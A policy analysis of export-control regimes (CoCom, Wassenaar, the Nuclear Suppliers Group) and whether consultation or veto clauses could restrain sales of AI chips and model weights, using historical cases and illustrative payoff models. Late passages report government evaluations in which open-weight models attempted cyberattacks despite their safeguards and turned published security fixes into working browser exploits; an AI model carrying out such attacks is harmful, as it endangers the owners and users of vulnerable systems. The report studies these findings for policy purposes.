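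Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg lied to their own governments. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two axes and were for a civilian facility in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controls were for the less capable model. Both governments issued licences based on these claims. As described, the goods fell below CoCom's limits, so the other members had no request to veto. The Soviet Union paid $17.4 million for the first four machines. Toshiba Machine sold it four more in 1983, for $10.7 million, disguised as drilling machines.

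The Japanese ministry trusted companies to file truthful applications, according to the National Academies. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account in the CIA's in-house journal, Japan denied the American allegations against Toshiba in 1986, then rejected a second approach that December using information Toshiba supplied. Washington presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Japan did not admit the violation until that spring or summer, about six years after the first deal.

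Toshiba Machine was the most famous seller of sophisticated milling machines to the Soviet Union, but not the only one. It seems to have learned from a competitor's success. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that Toshiba turned down a similar Soviet order in the mid-1970s, which a French company then apparently filled. A Norwegian inquiry found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 such machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*).

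Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and a court convicted the company and two of its executives. Congress added trade sanctions in 1988. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The case is much better evidence that companies could evade the veto than that doing so changed the military balance.

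A White House statement of September 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987) placed the main fault in national export control systems. One member's veto over another's sale depends on the exporting member's officials checking what the goods are and who will get them. AI chips come in a few well-known models, so a seller would find it harder to lie about their performance than Toshiba Machine did. Lying about the buyer would be easier, and a veto would not help if the exporting member believed the lie.

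### Why the committee ended

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc broke up. Its members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. The American delegation to its successor traced the closure to talks between Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in April 1993, but a journalist quoted by Lipson says Germany demanded it.

Several governments had reasons to let the committee end. The US government thought the embargo was holding back market reforms in Russia and China and the conversion of Russian arms factories to civilian work. Members worried more about their companies' competitiveness, and many felt that the United States had too much control over the committee.

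CoCom's members spent more than two years negotiating a replacement. In the meantime, each government applied the old controls at its own discretion, an arrangement some called "NoCom". The Wassenaar Arrangement began in July 1996 with 33 members, who had to exchange information and report certain sales but could not veto one another's exports.

The size of the new group made a veto less practical, since any of 33 governments could have blocked a sale, but Russia's membership mattered more. Russia had been CoCom's main target and had contracts to sell Iran submarines and tanks. The United States spent much of the negotiations trying to stop those sales. A veto would have let Washington block them, but it would also have let Moscow block American exports, so both governments would probably have rejected it.

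The members also disagreed about whom to restrict. France and Germany resisted naming Iran and Iraq as targets, and Wassenaar's founding text says the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. CoCom's veto worked because members first agreed on an embargo and then voted on exceptions to it. Without an agreed embargo, Wassenaar would have needed the power to block ordinary sales, which CoCom never had.

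### What held it together

One explanation is that Western Europe cooperated with the embargo to keep American aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A 1951 law, the Battle Act, allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to communist states. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's history of the embargo supports this explanation.

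Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), as Lipson explains, argues that the American threat to cut off aid was never credible because the United States wanted Western Europe to recover and the allies knew it. The Eisenhower administration even worked with the allies to break the link between aid and export controls. Mastanduno argues that the Korean War brought the allies' own preferences closer to Washington's.

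The evidence from after the early 1950s supports Mastanduno. By 1955 American aid had fallen below the value of Western Europe's trade with the East, yet CoCom lasted almost 40 more years. Washington never used the Battle Act's sanctions, although this may have been partly to avoid a quarrel. In the early years it also used CoCom's exceptions to justify continuing aid to allies that had sold embargoed goods.

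American pressure often failed when the allies disagreed with the policy. In 1957 one member unilaterally relaxed its controls on China, and the others followed because they saw no alternative, even though the United States was still giving substantial aid. In 1962 Washington wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, and it went to NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the NATO decision, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year.

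The unanimity rule cannot explain the committee's survival either. Governments had no legal duty to follow it and could override it. The rule also weakened the embargo in one respect. Removing an item from the list required unanimity, so one member's objection could keep controls in place that others no longer believed in. The 1987 National Academies panel warned that those governments might enforce the controls laxly, and recommended allowing items to be removed without a unanimous vote.

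Shared fear of the Soviet Union probably mattered most in holding CoCom together. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan told OTA that they would restrict military exports even without CoCom, and the committee ended within three years of the Soviet Union's collapse. American effort was the next most important factor. Washington proposed most of the controls, reviewed cases most closely and pushed the others to tighten enforcement in the 1980s. Its veto let it hold allies to a stricter standard for dual-use goods than they would have chosen, but only because they already accepted the embargo's main purpose.

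The embargo also cost the allies fairly little. The communist countries had few goods to sell in return for Western technology, and they accounted for only a small share of Japan's trade. When asked what would change without CoCom, European and Japanese officials generally said that things would be only slightly different. The large chip licences that Washington has approved for Chinese buyers suggest that AI suppliers would have more to lose from a similar embargo on China.

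## Does consultation without a veto restrain suppliers?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) never had a veto like CoCom's. French officials said in 1975 that they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British archives. Members could object to one another's sales, but the exporting country made the decision.

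Suppliers have sometimes abandoned or reduced a sale after an objection, but in the best-known cases the objector also controlled something the seller or buyer needed, such as finance, military aid or market access. Sales usually went ahead when the objectors had only the right to be heard.

| Planned transfer | Main objectors | How they objected | Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
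| French reprocessing plant for South Korea, 1975 | United States, Canada | Pressure on the buyer | South Korea cancelled | Reactor finance and the US alliance |
| French reprocessing plant for Pakistan, 1974–78 | United States | Pressure on buyer and seller | France withdrew | US pressure and a change in French policy |
| Russian rocket engines and technology for India, 1991–93 | United States | Sanctions, then a bargain | Russia supplied engines without the technology | Sanctions and access to the space market |
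| West German nuclear package for Brazil, 1975 | United States | Talks between governments | Germany kept the contract | Little US hold over either side |
| Russian fuel for Tarapur, India, 2000–01 | 32 NSG members | NSG meeting, protest notes | Russia shipped the fuel | Russia applied a safety exception itself |
| Chinese reactors at Chashma, Pakistan, from 2010 | United States and others | NSG meeting, bilateral protests | China built them | China relied on an earlier agreement |

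### Sales that suppliers gave up or cut back

In 1975 the French company SGN agreed to build South Korea a small reprocessing plant, which would have extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Washington suspected that President Park Chung-hee wanted the plutonium for a bomb. American officials put most of their pressure on Seoul, warning that the plant would endanger the alliance and US finance for South Korea's next power reactor. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, also objected. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

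The NSG was holding its first meetings in London, but its rules do not explain the cancellation. France accepted the guidelines around 28 November 1975, and they asked suppliers only to exercise restraint over reprocessing. The South Korean plant would have operated under international safeguards, so France could have built it and still claimed to follow the guidelines. In the 50,000-chip example, Washington's approach would amount to B warning D directly about the consequences of the purchase, without going through A's licensing office.

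That approach failed with Pakistan, which had signed a contract with the same French company. In August 1976 the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up its reprocessing plant, and warned that Congress might otherwise cut off aid. Pakistan refused. Washington had more success with France. By January 1977, Stewart reports, British officials believed that France had done all it could to show it was willing to cancel, but that Pakistan would not give way before its election in March. France told Pakistan that month that it would cancel, although the two governments argued about the contract until 1978.

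The suppliers' meetings played a small part in this. An NSG subgroup discussed reprocessing in October 1976 and reached no clear outcome. The new Carter administration then had a full meeting postponed from March to April 1977, and in the meantime made progress with France in private. The meetings may have affected the terms of the sale, since French officials told critics in 1975 that they had tightened the safeguards on the Pakistani plant. A rule requiring buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards would have done more, because Pakistan had not done so. Several members wanted this condition. Britain thought that four of the seven original members supported it and that two more would accept it if France did, but France refused.

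Cancelling the plant did not stop Pakistan's weapons programme either. The engineer A.Q. Khan had obtained designs for uranium centrifuges from the European enrichment company Urenco, and the country had working centrifuges by 1978. Pakistan bought much of the equipment from ordinary industrial suppliers.

#### Consulting without a forum

Some of that equipment consisted of inverters, which control the electric current that drives a motor. Elevators use them, but a centrifuge needs a type that runs at unusually high frequency. Britain learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy such inverters. By then the NSG had discussed dual-use goods without agreeing to control them, and after September 1977 its full membership did not meet until 1991. France had opposed further meetings, partly because it feared that developing countries would think the suppliers were uniting against them.

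Britain therefore had to approach other governments one at a time. In 1978 it decided to control its own exports of inverters. It then contacted five countries that it believed made them (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six others that it thought might do so. It did not approach the Soviet Union, because it feared that Moscow would use the information to draw Pakistan closer.

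Some governments agreed to controls, but slowly and with differing rules. Stewart blames the lack of a forum in which suppliers could review such goods systematically. This is the best evidence in the nuclear record that regular consultation has value even without a veto. But a working forum might not have stopped Pakistan. A British trade official doubted in 1978 that export controls would work in this case, and any controls agreed that year would have come too late to stop the first centrifuges from running.

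#### The rocket engines

The rocket-engine case involved much more open pressure. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burned liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States argued that the sale conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia took over the contract when the Soviet Union broke up, and both Russia and India replied that the engines were poorly suited to missiles because their fuel is difficult to store and slow to load. An American company had reportedly bid for the contract too, so some Indians suspected that the United States had a commercial motive.

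In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency. In July 1993 Russia agreed to deliver finished engines but withhold the technology for making them. That September it signed agreements with the United States that opened part of the commercial satellite-launch market to Russian rockets and prepared the way for Russia to join the space station project.

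A consultation clause can't explain this result, because Russia did not join the missile regime until 1995. Washington could cite the regime's guidelines as a standard, but Moscow changed the deal because of the sanctions and the offer of business. India had to develop the technology itself, and its own engine first flew successfully in January 2014. Russia's concession therefore probably delayed India by years, which is more than the other objections in this group achieved.

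### Sales that went ahead

In June 1975, while the London talks were under way, West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight power reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Ford administration raised its concerns privately, and the Carter administration pressed harder, sending Vice President Walter Mondale to discuss the deal in Bonn in January 1977. West Germany kept the contract but announced in June 1977 that it would not license further exports of reprocessing plants.

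The United States had less leverage here than in South Korea. West Germany wanted the work for its reactor industry, and Brazil did not depend on American troops. In 1974 the United States had also stopped guaranteeing enriched uranium for Brazil's future reactors, which gave Brazil a good reason to look for a supplier who would help it make its own fuel.

Much of Germany's deal with Brazil was never carried out. Brazil ran short of money, and only one of the eight reactors had entered service 25 years later. Brazil eventually mastered enrichment through a separate programme that used a different method. Treating the deal as a simple failure of consultation would therefore overstate how much Brazil gained from Germany's refusal to cancel it.

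#### Fuel for Tarapur

Russia's sale of fuel to India tested the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) more directly, since almost every other member objected before delivery. Since 1992 the NSG had required full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, for significant new exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. India had safeguards on the two American-built reactors at Tarapur but not on all its other facilities.

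Russia reportedly agreed in August 2000 to supply the Indian reactors with low-enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. The United States had supplied their fuel until 1980. At a special NSG meeting that December, 32 of 34 members declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments, GAO reports. The group had 39 members at the time, so the count omits five, and Russia was presumably one of the two that did not join.

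Russia delivered the uranium fuel to India early in 2001. Several governments and the European Union sent protest notes. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, Reeker (2001), speaking for the State Department, called on Russia to cancel the arrangement and said the matter would be important in U.S.-Russian talks, but he did not threaten a penalty.

Russia argued that the reactors needed the fuel to operate safely. The guidelines allow such supplies when they are essential for safety, but an operator that runs out of fuel can normally shut a reactor down. Russia was treating a risk to India's electricity supply as a risk of an accident. The group had no neutral body to rule on that argument, so Russia's interpretation prevailed over the objections of 32 other governments.

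Members had considered tightening these exceptions but were reluctant to limit their own freedom. In a letter summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 177-1373*, the British defence ministry doubted that a list of safety-critical items would be practical and warned against restricting national decisions on individual cases. Another paper in the same file, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 17-20 from FCO 177-1373*, stressed that a supplier should inform and consult the others before authorising any exception. Consultation did not stop the Tarapur shipment, even though the other members met and stated their view before the fuel left Russia.

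In March 2006, India announced another Russian delivery for Tarapur under the safety clause, RFE/RL (2006) reported, soon after Washington and New Delhi had agreed on their own nuclear deal. When a journalist asked whether the NSG would have to clear the supply, an Indian official replied that Russia had notified the group and identified the clause, and treated this as a sufficient answer, according to the transcript published by the Indian Embassy. On this reading, an exporter that names an exception has done all the rules require.

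#### Reactors at Chashma

China relied on the exception for existing contracts. In the 1990s it had begun building a reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, the site once chosen for the French reprocessing plant, and it signed for a second shortly before joining the NSG in 2004. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that Russia and China continued to honour older contracts with India and Pakistan.

The dispute began around 2010, when China's plans to build a third and fourth reactor at Chashma in Pakistan became public. The United States said that China would need an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since Pakistan did not have full-scope safeguards. China replied that an agreement from before it joined the group already covered the new reactors. Members raised the sale at their 2010 plenary in New Zealand but took no joint action, and the reactors started operating in 2016 and 2017. China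 later built two larger reactors near Karachi.

When members adopted the 1992 rule, British officials described a presumption that suppliers would bring existing contracts into line as soon as possible. China instead extended its older arrangement to new reactors. Outsiders could not test China's claim, because it did not publish the earlier agreement. The same problem could arise with AI chips if A signed a broad framework agreement with D just before joining a regime and later presented each new order as part of it.

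### The exemption for India

The members' treatment of India made the Chinese sale harder to oppose. On 6 September 2008 the NSG exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, which allowed members to sell it reactors and fuel for civilian use. The United States had asked for the exemption so it could carry out its nuclear agreement with India.

The group decides such questions by consensus, so any member could have blocked the change. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland expressed reservations in August because the draft attached too few conditions, and that meeting ended without a decision. Members agreed in September after three days of intense American diplomacy. India helped by publicly repeating that it would continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and would not spread sensitive technology.

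The objectors therefore had a real veto and did not use it. They were small states facing the United States, several other large suppliers and India, and a lone holdout would have taken all the blame. This weakens the idea that objections to Tarapur failed only because members had no formal power to block the sale.

In return, the sceptical governments secured requirements to report approved transfers and consult regularly. If a member calls a meeting, the members act under the guidelines' general consultation paragraph.

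Under that paragraph as it stands today, suppliers are asked only to consider suspending their transfers if a recipient carries out a nuclear test. Critics most wanted India's exemption to end automatically if India tested a bomb, but it does not. A member that had sold India a reactor could attend the meeting, hear every objection and continue to deliver fuel. American law is stricter about American exports, but it can't bind Russia or France.

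*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) argues that the group avoided geostrategic confrontation for its first twenty years, but that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China has entered its deliberations since the 1990s, largely because of India. The early calm is less impressive because the full group did not meet for 14 of those twenty years. The later disputes show that consultation became harder once members were arguing about each other's strategic partners. An AI chip regime that included both the United States and China would have that problem from the start.

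### How often members consult

Disputes like Tarapur are rare, and most consultation concerns ordinary licences. Much of it starts with a refusal, because the no-undercut rules require a member to consult only if another member has reported refusing a similar sale.

In 2002 GAO found that three countries had submitted 66 per cent of the 951 refusal notices it counted across the four main regimes. The share of members that had never reported a refusal ranged from 45 per cent in one regime to 65 per cent in another. Some of these governments may have received no applications worth refusing, but officials could not explain the gaps in reporting. GAO found no sign that anyone had investigated them, although an internal analysis of one regime had recommended doing so two years earlier.

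Reports also came late. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement submitted only about 36 per cent of notices on time, although its secretariat warned that the database was still incomplete. The United States, one of the most active reporters, told the others only after an exporter had finished or given up its appeal.

The European Union publishes more recent figures for arms exports. Its members have a no-undercut rule for arms as well as for dual-use goods. They started 35 consultations under the arms rule in 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026). The most common destinations were the United Arab Emirates, with five, and Georgia and Turkey, with four each.

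Germany's refusals prompted 12 of the 35 consultation requests, twice as many as any other member's, which fits its record on the Typhoon. Italy made the most requests, eight, and received none, so it was often considering sales that others had turned down. France received five requests and made none.

Thirty-five is a small number, but members also refuse few arms licences. They rejected 79 applications in 2023 and 123 in 2022, according to the *26th Annual Report on Arms Exports (for 2023) launched*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). They refuse more licences for dual-use goods, the category that would include AI chips. Member states reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That is about one refusal for every 38 individual licences, a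 rate similar to CoCom's in the 1970s.

The arms figures count consultations but don't show how they ended, so the public can't tell whether Italy went ahead with any of its eight sales. Governments know more, because their shared database holds the results of consultations as well as the refusals, according to an EU (2008) report. If the EU published even the number of sales that went ahead after consultation, outsiders could measure restraint much better than they can from the famous disputes.

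Diplomatic protests are even harder to assess. The State Department gave GAO about 100 notes on questionable exports that it had sent to other governments between 1998 and 2002. Defence and commerce officials estimated that the United States had delivered about as many in 2001 alone, just to members of the missile regime. The State Department could not say how many notes it had sent in total, or whether the sale had stopped in each case.

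### The deals that leave no record

A clause may work best when a government never has to invoke it, because a company that expects an objection may not apply for a licence, as happened under CoCom. The Council of the EU notes that arms makers do the same, and warns that a low number of refusals therefore does not show how strict a policy is.

The 1970s offer some evidence of this kind of restraint. France announced in December 1976 that it would authorise no further exports of reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed six months later. Nobody can count the sales these decisions prevented, or separate the influence of the London meetings from that of American pressure. The guidelines may have helped by assuring both governments that a competitor would face the same expectation.

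Failed objections also get more attention than successful ones. A sale that goes ahead over protests produces public statements and a visible reactor, while a government that backs down in private talks has good reason to keep quiet. The known cases are therefore likely to understate how often objections work. GAO reports that experts credit the NSG with helping to persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full-scope safeguards, and the missile regime with helping to end programmes in several countries. It cautions that governments were also using other tools, so these results can't be attributed to the regimes alone.

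The United States was also a leading objector in all six of the main cases. It could offer aircraft, finance reactors and impose sanctions on a foreign space agency. A Dutch or Korean government that objected to an American chip sale would have fewer such tools, and no mid-sized supplier in these cases stopped a larger one's sale through consultation alone. Germany did hold up British sales of the Typhoon, but by withholding parts.

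## Would such clauses make AI safer?

In the nuclear cases, objections seldom stopped a determined exporter. A clause could still make AI safer if it changed what suppliers expect of one another. A government may approve a risky sale because it thinks a competitor will otherwise make it. If every supplier reasons this way, they all sell goods they would all rather withhold.

Suppose A and B can both supply the 50,000 chips that the company in D wants. A single seller would earn 10 from the order, or each would earn 5 if they shared it. Either way, the chips reach D and do 8 of harm to A and 8 to B, perhaps because D's army uses them against both countries. These figures are illustrative.

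| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0 each | A loses 8, B gains 2 |
| A sells | A gains 2, B loses 8 | Each loses 3 |

A does better by selling, whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 2 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B sells, the harm comes anyway, and A loses 3 by selling and 8 by refusing. B faces the same choice, so both sell and each loses 3, although each would have got 0 if both had refused.

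This problem arises only if the harm to each supplier is between 5 and 10. Below 5, the two are better off sharing the sale than refusing it together. Above 10, a lone seller would lose more than it gained, so each government will refuse as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Belfield expects something like this last case for chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), he argues that chip-producing states would not supply a "compute haven", a country that lets companies train advanced AI without safeguards, because unsafe systems from there could damage the suppliers too. If he is right, suppliers mainly need reassurance that the others will also refuse, and a duty to notify might be enough.

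But governments disagree about how large the harm is. About a year ago President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, one of its more advanced chips, although experts warned that it would help China modernise its army, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The United States also put a 25 per cent tariff on these chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), so it has its own revenue to weigh against the risk.

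### Catching a breach sooner

A veto would solve the problem in the example if both governments honoured it, since each would block the other's sale. But A has as much reason to ignore B's veto as to break a promise not to sell. A will hold back only if a breach would hurt it later.

Suppose the two governments face a similar order in every period. Each refuses until the other sells, after which neither trusts the other again and both sell. If A breaches, it gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later period. Whether this is worthwhile for A depends on its discount factor, d, which is the share of a payoff's value that remains if it comes one period later. The later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d) today, which equals the gain of 2 when d is 0.4. Both governments therefore keep refusing if each values next period's payoff at 40 per cent or more of the same payoff now.

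If B notices the breach one period late, A earns 2 in each of two periods before the losses begin, so restraint is worthwhile for A only if its discount factor is at least 0.63. If B notices two periods late, the minimum is 0.74. A government that expects the next few years to settle who leads in AI may have a much lower discount factor than that, because it cares less about what comes afterwards.

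Consultation helps because it reveals breaches earlier. If A must notify B and then wait before shipping, B can match A's offer. A would then never be the only seller, so it would lose 3 from the start by breaching and would not benefit at any discount factor. Wassenaar's notices can't have this effect because they may arrive up to 60 days after the approval.

This works only for sales that governments admit to, so it misses smuggling and secret cheating by governments. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in November 2026, after authorities had spent more than two years investigating whether it had diverted chips to China, HeadTopics reports. In March, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Super Micro in another smuggling case. If governments could hide their own breaches for two years, and an order came up every quarter,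 they would need a discount factor of about 0.90 per quarter to keep restraining themselves.

Cloud rentals are harder to detect than shipments, so a member could publicly refuse a sale and let its cloud companies rent the buyer computing power instead. Chatham House argues that when countries act alone, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their rules. It adds that American and Chinese companies dominate the infrastructure, so controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them.

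Consultation would expose such rentals only if members shared data from their cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says some of the necessary tools are usable now, because cloud companies already record chip use, power draw and network traffic for billing. Software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that count their own computations could give better evidence, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use.

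### Sellers outside the regime

A and B gain nothing by refusing if D can buy the same chips from a country that never joined. Suppose such an outsider sells to D with probability q whenever A and B both refuse. Each then expects to lose 8q, compared with 3 when both sell. Refusing together is better only if q is below 0.375. If the outsider also competed when the members sold, and took a third of the order, the limit would rise to about 0.47, because selling would earn the members less.

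The outsider makes cooperation harder well before q reaches that limit. Each member has less to lose by breaking its word, so it needs a higher discount factor to resist selling on its own.

| Chance that the outsider sells | Discount factor needed if members see a breach at once | If they see it one period late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

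The quality of the outsider's goods matters as much as q, the chance that it sells them. If its chips did half as much harm as the members' chips, refusing would be better as long as q was below 0.75. If they did less than three-eighths as much harm, refusing would be better even if the outsider always sold.

For the most advanced chips, q is probably still low. Belfield points out that they are hard to stockpile and that many steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Huawei, the obvious outsider, aims to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expects demand to exceed that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The order from D would take a fifteenth of that output, and Huawei already has orders from Alibaba,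 ByteDance and Tencent. Its manufacturer, SMIC, works without extreme ultraviolet lithography and gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC.

Smaller orders are easier for Huawei to fill. Malaysia's state project would use the older Ascend 910C, because the 950 series is still in limited production. The Business Times reports that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by a wide margin. If Malaysia goes ahead, it will be the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei has also offered to build a data centre for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration responded by working on a counterbid. As in the example, an outsider's offer can push a member into selling.

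When the buyer is Chinese, a member that refuses a sale may face competition from another member. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, HeadTopics reports. That is more than Huawei's production target for all of 2026. If the Netherlands or South Korea had joined the United States in refusing such sales, a change of policy in Washington would have been a bigger threat to them than Huawei.

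Huawei's position could improve quickly, since SMIC plans a fivefold increase in its most advanced production over two years. A veto might speed this up. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and Europe did so despite its alliance with Washington. Buyers who feared a veto over their chips would have the same reason to pay for an alternative, which would raise q.

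### Weights that nobody can recall

In the repeated example, the members lose from one sale and then deal with the next. Chips partly fit this pattern, because A can hold back later batches if D diverts the first. Model weights are delivered all at once. Punishing A afterwards might deter the release of a later model, but it can't undo the first release.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, and anyone can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. Recipients may value the same permanence. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states without frontier developers to keep lawfully obtained weights as insurance against losing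 access to foreign services.

Suppliers outside any Western regime already publish strong models. The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese, among them Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December, the engineer Sebastian Raschka put the gap at 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

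Members of a regime that withheld all their most advanced weights would therefore gain a lead of between three and ten months over the rest of the world. In the example's terms, the outsider is almost certain to sell, but only after a delay. The delay has some value because defenders can use it. The clearest case is cyber tools, where Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in October.

Some commentators think the delay is already too short to matter. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made it pointless to restrict Anthropic's Mythos. A joint British and American test the following month suggests that this was premature. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome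 browser. Kimi K3 never gained the full control needed to hijack a machine, whereas the most capable closed models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. On a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Even at one success in ten, a model anyone can download can break into a small, weakly defended network on its own. If the gap between open and closed models stays as it was in October, open models will match October's best closed models by about May 2027.

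The outsiders may also restrain themselves. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the change, though it still beat its predecessor. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Also in October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that look for software flaws.

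These steps are modest, and the Chinese controls are only a draft. But they mean that q depends partly on Beijing's choices, so a consultation channel that included China might reduce the risk from open models more than a veto among Western suppliers could.

Chips also limit who can use published weights. Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3, and calls the model open but says most people who have it can't run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower on a common index than the best open model overall. A clause on chips and cloud rentals could therefore still do some good after the weights are public, mainly against small groups. A government can afford 64 chips, and anyone, including a small group, can pay a company to run the model for them.

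### Sales that a veto should let through

Now suppose that the sale to D harms each supplier by only 3. If A sells alone, it gains 7 and B loses 3, a joint gain of 4. With a veto, B can block the sale, so that neither gains or loses, or sell its consent. If A paid B 5, each would gain 2.

If both governments knew the true harm, this bargaining would block the dangerous sales and allow the others. When the harm is 8, A's profit is only 2, so it can't pay the 8 that B would need. But only B knows how much a sale worries it, and it may exaggerate to raise its price. If B insists that the harm is 8, A can offer at most 7 and the sale fails. The calculation also leaves out everyone who has no veto. D's people might benefit from the chips, and other countries might suffer from them.

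Some transfers make the other suppliers safer. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw, until then known only to attackers, in the widely used database software SQLite, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country can lose access to the best models for its own defence while attackers use open models or misuse commercial accounts. The American directive of June 2026 showed that one government can cut off allied defenders by order. A veto would give every member a similar power over the others' customers.

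If a transfer is blocked, defenders can still use weaker models for much of the routine work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code. They lose the most in finding unknown flaws, where the strongest models have the largest lead. Even a temporary hold takes away time to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and in July it estimated that gap at four to seven months. A 30-day standstill on giving an ally a defensive model would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it.

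Safety testing could suffer in the same way. For their joint assessment, the British and American institutes ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Such testing requires more dangerous access than ordinary customers get, and some safety research requires the weights themselves. If a clause covered all access by foreign governments, a third member could stop one ally from testing another's model, unless the drafters exempted such work.

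Consultation can also do harm when nobody objects, because A has to give the others enough information to judge the sale. For chips, this might include the buyer's identity and the site of its data centre. For a model that looks for software flaws, it might include which systems the model can break into and which customers haven't fixed them yet. Attackers may need very little of this information. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox, published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

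Governments have withheld information for fear of such leaks before. Britain, for example, left the Soviet Union out of its 1978 approaches on inverters. An AI regime that included China might reduce the danger from open models, but the other members would hesitate to tell China which flaws their own models had found.

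## What would they do to competition?

A consultation or veto clause would affect which companies win orders. It could stop a competitor from taking a sale that another government refused. But it could also reveal a seller's customers to competitors, or lead buyers to prefer goods that no foreign government can block. Most of the evidence comes from arms and satellite exports.

### Orders that one member refuses

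A refused order may go to a foreign competitor, as happened with the TASS computer contract. One purpose of coordinating controls is to avoid putting US exporters at a disadvantage to foreign competitors who might be freer to sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*.

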